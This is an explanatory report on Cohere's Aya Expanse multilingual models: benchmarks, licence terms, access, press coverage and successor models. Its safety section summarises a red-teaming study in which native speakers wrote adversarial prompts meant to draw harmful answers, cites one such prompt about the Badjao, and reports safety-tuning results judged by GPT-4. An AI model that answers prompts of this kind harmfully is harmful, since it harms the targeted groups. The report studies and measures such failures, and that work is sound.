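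The commonsense column averages three tests of skills such as picking the sensible ending to a story or working out whom a pronoun refers to. Global-MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with translations that professional and volunteer annotators improved. MGSM has 250 school mathematics problems, here in seven languages. For translation to and from English, chrF++ measures how much the model's translation overlaps with a human one, and xCOMET, a trained model, estimates quality.

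Translation is Aya Expanse's clearest strength, as both models lead their groups on both measures. *Hearing to Translate* supports this, as it chose the 32B over Google's newer Gemma 3 27B because the 32B did better on more language pairs. But the new training recipe may account for only a little of this strength, because Aya 23 35B had already scored 57.8 and 93.1, ahead of every rival in the larger group.

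In mathematics, the 8B leads its group and the 32B trails only Llama 3.1 70B. Dang and colleagues write that the 8B has "over twice the accuracy" of Aya 23 8B, but the scores are 67.0 and 36.6, a ratio of 1.8, as their introduction correctly states. Some rivals' scores also look oddly low. Qwen 2.5 32B is more than four times the size of Qwen 2.5 7B but scores only 4.6 points higher, and it finishes behind Aya Expanse 8B. The lab's strict-match scoring accepts a final answer only in the expected form, so some rivals may have lost points for formatting rather than arithmetic.

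On Global-MMLU, Aya Expanse 8B scores 9.1 points below Qwen 2.5 7B and 8.9 below Gemma 2 9B, although GPT-4o rated its answers above theirs. The 32B model scores 8.1 points below Qwen 2.5 32B.

The answer GPT-4o prefers as a judge may not be the correct one. Suppose someone asks in Greek when a treaty was signed. One model gives a fluent paragraph of background with the wrong year, and the other gives the right year in clumsy Greek. Only the second would be marked correct on an exam with an answer key. GPT-4o has no answer key, so it may well choose the first unless it catches the mistake. Many requests, such as for a letter or a plan, have no single correct answer, so the judge has to go by clarity, completeness and style.

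A model gets most of its factual knowledge from pre-training, while preference training mainly changes how it presents what it knows. Aya Expanse's new work was in post-training, so it makes sense that the appeal of its answers improved faster than their accuracy. Exams such as Global-MMLU don't measure writing quality, so a model can pick the right option and still write stiff, unnatural Hindi. The win rates are therefore more useful to people who want help with writing, and Global-MMLU is more useful to people who want factual answers.

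One of the lab's benchmarks, INCLUDE, avoids translation by taking its questions from local academic and professional exams in 44 languages, including many that Aya Expanse doesn't support. The 8B scored 37.2%, compared with 34.0% for Aya 23 8B, and the 32B scored 51.4%, compared with 45.7% for Aya 23 35B. These gains are modest, and smaller than those on Global-MMLU (5.6 and 9.0 points). Dang and colleagues don't report INCLUDE scores for any rival model. Those scores would have been the best check on whether the translated tests inflate any model's results.

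### Safety

Cohere claimed at launch that its multilingual preference training had brought "large gains both in general performance and safety", and Cohere Labs lists safety tuning among the methods behind the 32B. Neither gives a safety score for Aya Expanse. Dang and colleagues cite earlier research on safety tuning but report no safety results, and none of their benchmarks tests for harmful answers. These documents therefore don't show how far the new models improved on Aya 23 8B, which had given harmful responses to about half of a set of adversarial prompts. SiliconANGLE mentions safety gains of up to 10% from model merging, but that number comes from the merging study, which used Aya 23 8B.

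The main evidence behind the claim is *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*. Aakanksha and colleagues paid native speakers of eight languages to write prompts that invite harmful answers, and collected 7,419. The speakers labelled 66% of them as global harms, which people would recognise anywhere, and 34% as local harms, which depend on knowing a culture. One of the local prompts asks in Filipino why the Badjao, an indigenous group in the Philippines, shouldn't be educated.

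The team then trained an older checkpoint of Aya 23 8B in six languages: English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. They took 100 of the prompts per language and had Cohere's Command R+ write variations on them. Command R+ and Aya 23 35B each answered the variations, and GPT-4 chose the better answer. This produced 5,457 safety examples, which the team mixed with 30,000 general ones. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers cut harmful responses by 56.6%. Fine-tuning followed by DPO cut them by 54.7% but gave better general answers. DPO without the fine-tuning worked much less well. Both trained models were also worse at translation than the original, probably because the mixture contained no translation examples.

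The benefit varied a lot by language. On human-written prompts, harmful answers fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but by only 32.1% in French, where local harms increased. Training on local harms alone worked best against both local and global harms. With DPO, it reduced local harms by 71.1% and global harms by 77.8%, compared with 59.7% and 64.3% when the training data included both. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that the model learns something about harm in general from the local examples, but they don't establish why training on them alone works better.

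All these reductions rely on GPT-4 to decide what is harmful. The team checked it by asking native speakers to rate a sample of answers in the six languages:

| Model | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to people | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.8% | 56.7% | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuned | 11.2% | 25.6% | 81.8% |
| DPO without fine-tuning | 22.3% | 38.3% | 75.3% |
| DPO after fine-tuning | 14.4% | 30.5% | 79.7% |

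Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement as high, which seems generous. For the original model, two raters who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree about 47% of the time, so 66.8% is only a moderate improvement on chance. People also found roughly twice as much harm as GPT-4 did in most rows. The human raters may have applied a stricter standard, but Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that LLM judges may be poorly calibrated for culturally sensitive material. The human ratings do confirm that the training helped. With DPO after fine-tuning, the harmful share fell by 46% on the human ratings and 53% on GPT-4's, but people still considered almost a third of that model's answers harmful.

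The study shows that Cohere had a method that works, but it doesn't measure how safe Aya Expanse is. The released models were developed differently from those in the study, cover 17 more languages and were repeatedly merged by weighted average, which reduced safety somewhat in Cohere's own merging experiments. Tests in one language at a time may also miss failures. Cohere (2026), writing about projects built on Tiny Aya, a later family of small open-weight models, reported that safety behaviour shifts dramatically when a prompt mixes languages and called for evaluations beyond single-language benchmarks. Anyone planning to deploy Aya Expanse can start with the prompts from the *Prism* study, which are public and cover six of the models' languages, but should have native speakers rate at least some of the answers.

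## Using the models: licence, access, reception and successors

Anyone can download Aya Expanse free of charge, but the licence covers only non-commercial use, which rules the models out for many potential users regardless of quality.

### What the licence allows

Cohere released the weights under the Creative Commons Attribution-NonCommercial 4.0 licence (CC BY-NC) and added its own Acceptable Use Policy. Under the licence, people may copy, modify and share the models for non-commercial purposes, provided they credit Cohere and note any changes.

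To download the models from Hugging Face, a user has to log in, accept these terms and give contact details. The form in Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Aya Expanse 8B* has fields for name, affiliation and country, and a checkbox for agreeing to non-commercial use only. Submitting it also signs the user up for emails about Cohere's research and products.

Cohere's licence keeps the standard Creative Commons definition of non-commercial: "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation". According to Creative Commons' *NonCommercial interpretation*, this depends on the use, not the user, so a company's use can be non-commercial and a charity's can be commercial.

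The licence allows a university researcher to study how the 32B model handles Polish grammar and publish the results. They may also fine-tune the model and share the new version, again only for non-commercial use. It is less clear whether the licence allows the study if a company pays for it and plans to use the results in a product. Creative Commons warns that not all educational uses are non-commercial, so being at a university doesn't by itself make the use non-commercial.

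A start-up can't use the downloaded models to run a paid translation service, or one that is free at first to attract paying customers. In Cohere's view, it also can't run a model privately and sell only the translations. When mrfakename asked about this in *Question*, a Hugging Face thread about one of Cohere's Command models, Cohere Labs replied that the non-commercial restriction covers both hosting a model and using its outputs.

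The legal basis for restricting outputs is less clear. A Creative Commons licence controls how people copy and adapt a work, and it is uncertain whether a model's output counts as an adaptation of the model. Creative Commons also holds that a licensor's explanations of "non-commercial" never become part of the licence. But the licence incorporates Cohere's Acceptable Use Policy, which bans generating synthetic data for commercial purposes. The ban includes data for training, improving or benchmarking a product, so a company can't use Aya Expanse as a teacher model for a commercial one. The start-up's safest option is to ask Cohere for a commercial licence.

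A charity that runs a free helpline probably qualifies, because its main purpose is to help callers. The answer would be less clear if a sponsor paid the charity for each conversation, or if a contractor charged a fee to host the model. Under the Acceptable Use Policy, the charity would also need any legal authority and consent the law requires to collect or infer health information about callers, and it couldn't pass off the model's replies as a person's. It should also run its own safety tests, since Cohere gives no safety scores in the launch post or the technical report.

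Anyone who breaks the terms automatically loses the right to use the models, but regains it by fixing the problem within 30 days of discovering it. Cohere can stop distributing the models at any time, though people who already have copies keep their rights. The licence links to an Acceptable Use Policy on a separate web page without specifying a version, so it is unclear whether later changes to the policy would bind people who have already downloaded the models.

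### Why the models are not open source

Aya 101 came with far fewer restrictions. Cohere released both the model and its training data under Apache 2.0 (Willison, 2024), which allows commercial use and grants rights to the relevant patents, while Cohere's licence for Aya Expanse excludes patent rights. The start-up could therefore build its translation service on Aya 101, but it would be using an older and weaker model.

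The Open Source Initiative defines a licence as open source only if it allows use of the software for any purpose, including business. CC BY-NC doesn't, and Creative Commons acknowledges that its non-commercial licences aren't "open licenses" under a similar standard, the Open Definition. Willison (2025) called a later Cohere model, Command A, "open weights but very much not open source" because of the same restrictions.

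Changing the licence on the weights would not make Aya Expanse open by every definition. One criterion in the OSAI Index, which assesses how open AI models are, is whether approved open-source licences cover the whole project, including its data sources and training code. Cohere released the weights and a test set, but not the preference pairs or the reward model.

Cohere Labs says it hopes the release will make "community-based research efforts more accessible". In *License*, a Hugging Face thread about Cohere's earlier Command R, users asked the company to switch to a more permissive licence, either Apache 2.0 or MIT. Cohere replied that it wanted researchers and developers to experiment and build for non-commercial purposes. It said it had chosen CC BY-NC because people already knew the licence and other developers had used it for models.

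The restriction benefits Cohere commercially, because it can still sell access to the models while its competitors can't. But it also limits how much the release can do to narrow the language gap. A small company in Ukraine can study how well Aya Expanse writes Ukrainian, but needs Cohere's permission to build a product with it. The restriction hardly limits researchers, so the release fits its stated purpose better than the wider aim of spreading AI to more languages.

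### Ways to use the models

Downloading the weights gives the most control, but the user has to supply the hardware. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone need about 16 GB of memory for the 8B and 64 GB for the 32B. Compressed versions need less, usually with some loss of quality. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, also offers both sizes under the same non-commercial terms and lists about 858,000 downloads.

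Developers who don't want to run Aya Expanse themselves can use the 32B through Cohere's API, which lets their programs send prompts to a model on Cohere's computers. The 8B is no longer available this way. In *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026), Cohere announced that requests to the 8B would fail from 4 April 2026 and recommended three of its Command models for chat instead. The retirement doesn't affect downloaded copies.

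Cohere's documentation page for Aya Expanse is misleading on two points. It still lists the 8B among the API models, although the company's newer overview marks it as retired. It also recommends Aya Expanse for customer support and content creation, mostly business uses that the licence on the weights would rule out. Separate terms govern the API, so a business should confirm with Cohere which uses those terms allow before building on the API.

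Cohere lets people try the model in an online playground, on a Hugging Face demonstration page and in a WhatsApp chat, which is free and has no message limit. The WhatsApp version can't search a collection of documents before answering or use external tools, according to the longer documentation page, although Cohere's *Aya Expanse is Available on WhatsApp!* says the app offers all of the model's functionality.

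### How the press and developers received the release

Trade publications mostly repeated Cohere's own figures, and none of the four launch articles discussed here reports an independent test. Some also introduced errors. VentureBeat gave the larger model's size as 35B instead of 32B and wrote that Aya Expanse uses much of the same recipe as Aya 101. But Cohere had changed the base model since Aya 101, and its studies of arbitrage, multilingual preference training and merging all came later.

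SiliconANGLE reported that the 32B had beaten "Gemma 2 72B". Google made no such model, and the comparison was actually with Gemma 2 27B. The error made a narrow lead over a slightly smaller model look like a win over one more than twice the 32B's size.

SiliconANGLE also wrote that feedback from "human teachers" guided the late stages of training, but Dang and colleagues describe an automatic reward model. This is the more serious mistake, because it suggests that people checked the answers for cultural fit. The trade magazine MultiLingual repeated the claim about human feedback, citing SiliconANGLE. In *Cohere for AI Launches Aya Expanse to Help Close the Language Gap*, McKay contrasted the models with ones trained on Western-centred human feedback and wrote that Aya Expanse "incorporates feedback across multilingual contexts", but did not mention that a model supplied that feedback.

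Aymeric Roucher, a machine-learning engineer, gave a more careful account in a short post titled *Aya Expanse*. He called the models great and correctly explained that a reward model chose among the teachers' answers. But he warned that the performance figures came from only one benchmark, and suggested waiting for results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking run by Hugging Face. The wider set of tests that Cohere published in December justified his warning, as Aya Expanse led in translation but trailed several rivals on general knowledge.

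Clark called the results "encouraging" and saw the release as a move away from a future in which English dominates AI. That assessment is fair for the languages the models cover, such as Greek and Ukrainian.

On the day the 32B was released, AaronFeng753 pointed out in *Wrong "max_position_embeddings" value?* that its configuration file set the context length at 8,192 tokens, while Cohere's model card gave it as 128K. Cohere For AI replied that its code followed the Llama implementation, which would need an impractically large block of memory at 128K, and that the model could handle the full length with better code. Mazyod, in *Context Length Set to 8K?*, then reported the same limit in Ollama's version. Anyone planning to use the 32B on long documents should check this setting in their own software and test the model on a long document before relying on it.

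Aya Expanse seems to have attracted less attention from programmers than Aya 101. Plushcap's *Cohere on HN* lists 13 posts about Cohere that scored at least 10 points on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. The Aya 101 announcement comes first with 191 points, and Aya Expanse doesn't appear. This is weak evidence, since Plushcap may have missed posts and programmers also talk in many other places.

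### What researchers have done with the models

Researchers have used Aya Expanse to translate text and have also evaluated it. *Hearing to Translate* (Papi, Garcia Gilabert and colleagues, 2025) compares speech translation systems, including 12 pipelines in which a speech model transcribes a recording and a language model translates the text. The pipelines combine four speech models with three language models: Aya Expanse, Gemma and Tower+, a model specialised in translation. The paper compares them with four speech models that translate speech directly and six language models that can process audio.

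The tests covered 16 benchmarks and 13 language pairs, and included recordings with background noise, regional accents and hesitant speech. The pipelines were the most reliable overall, although the newest audio-capable language models matched or beat them in some conditions. So a text-only model such as Aya Expanse could still be a useful part of a speech translation system in late 2025.

But the study paired English with only seven languages: German, Dutch, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese and Chinese. Other models serve all seven well, so the result provides little evidence of Aya Expanse's value in Hebrew or Vietnamese.

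*CLaS-Bench* (2026) used the 8B, along with Llama 3.1 8B, to study how to make a model answer in a chosen language. The benchmark has 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages. A model might receive a question in Korean and have to answer in Spanish, and every combination of languages gives 71,680 cases. The researchers compared ordinary instructions, such as "Respond in German", with steering, which changes the model's internal activity while it is writing. They combined two measures into one score:

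steering score = 2 × F × R / (F + R)

F is the share of answers in the right language, and R is the average relevance of the answers, which the language model Qwen3-8B judges on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula penalises a method that does well on only one of them. If 90% of the answers are in the right language but the average relevance is 0.3, the score is 0.45, below the simple average of 0.6.

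With Llama, English instructions scored 67.7 out of 100 on average, while the best steering method scored 84.5. That method measures the average difference between the model's internal activity in two languages and adds the difference to that activity as the model writes. These figures compare ways of controlling a model, so they don't show whether Aya Expanse is better than Llama.

The benchmark is still useful for evaluating Aya Expanse. It covers all of the model's languages except Hebrew, plus ten that the model doesn't officially support, such as Swahili, Thai and Georgian. Native speakers also corrected the benchmark's machine-translated questions, a step Cohere did not arrange for m-ArenaHard.

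Neither study shows how Aya Expanse compares with the leading models of 2026. Hugging Face lists a score of 45.4% for the 32B on MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam in English with up to ten options per question. This is far better than guessing, but the exam doesn't test the model's main purpose, working well in many languages.

Cohere's product range is a better sign of how the field has moved on. It now includes Command A Translate, a specialised model from August 2025 that covers the same 23 languages, and North Small Translate, which covers more than 50 and uses 25 billion of its 218 billion parameters at a time. The launch win rates compare Aya Expanse only with models from 2024, so anyone choosing a model now should test Aya Expanse against current ones in the languages they need.

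### Aya Vision and Tiny Aya

Aya Vision, which Cohere released in March 2025, can also process images. For example, a user can send a photograph of a sign and ask about it in Turkish. The models come in 8B and 32B sizes and cover the same 23 languages as Aya Expanse. Cohere built the 32B model on Aya Expanse and the 8B model on Command R7B.

*Equally Fluent in Many Languages*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Aya Vision's weights are again for non-commercial use only and that Cohere has not disclosed the training datasets. Aya Vision accepts up to 16,000 tokens of text and images together, compared with the 128K listed for Aya Expanse 32B, so it isn't a full replacement for long documents. Cohere retired Aya Vision 8B from its API on the same day as Aya Expanse 8B, but still offers Aya Vision 32B.

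Tiny Aya (2026) has 3.35 billion parameters, about two-fifths as many as Aya Expanse 8B, but supports 70 languages. Cohere's *Aya Family of Models* describes it as designed to run locally on any device. At 16 bits per parameter, its weights take up about 6.7 GB, which can fit in the memory of many laptops.

After Aya 101, Cohere cut the number of languages to leave more capacity for each. Tiny Aya restores many of the dropped languages in a much smaller model, and Cohere has trained specialised versions to ease the trade-off between the number of languages and the capacity for each. Tiny Aya Global is designed for the best balance across all regions. Earth is strongest in West Asian and African languages, Fire in South Asian languages, and Water in those of Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Each version supports all 70 languages.

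All four versions are available through Cohere's API and as open weights on Hugging Face, with a context length of 8K tokens. Cohere's model overview doesn't state their licence or compare them with Aya Expanse. A user whose language is outside the original 23 has a clear reason to try Tiny Aya first. For a language that both support, such as Hindi, users would need to test both, because Tiny Aya has a regional version for South Asia, while Aya Expanse has more parameters spread across far fewer languages.
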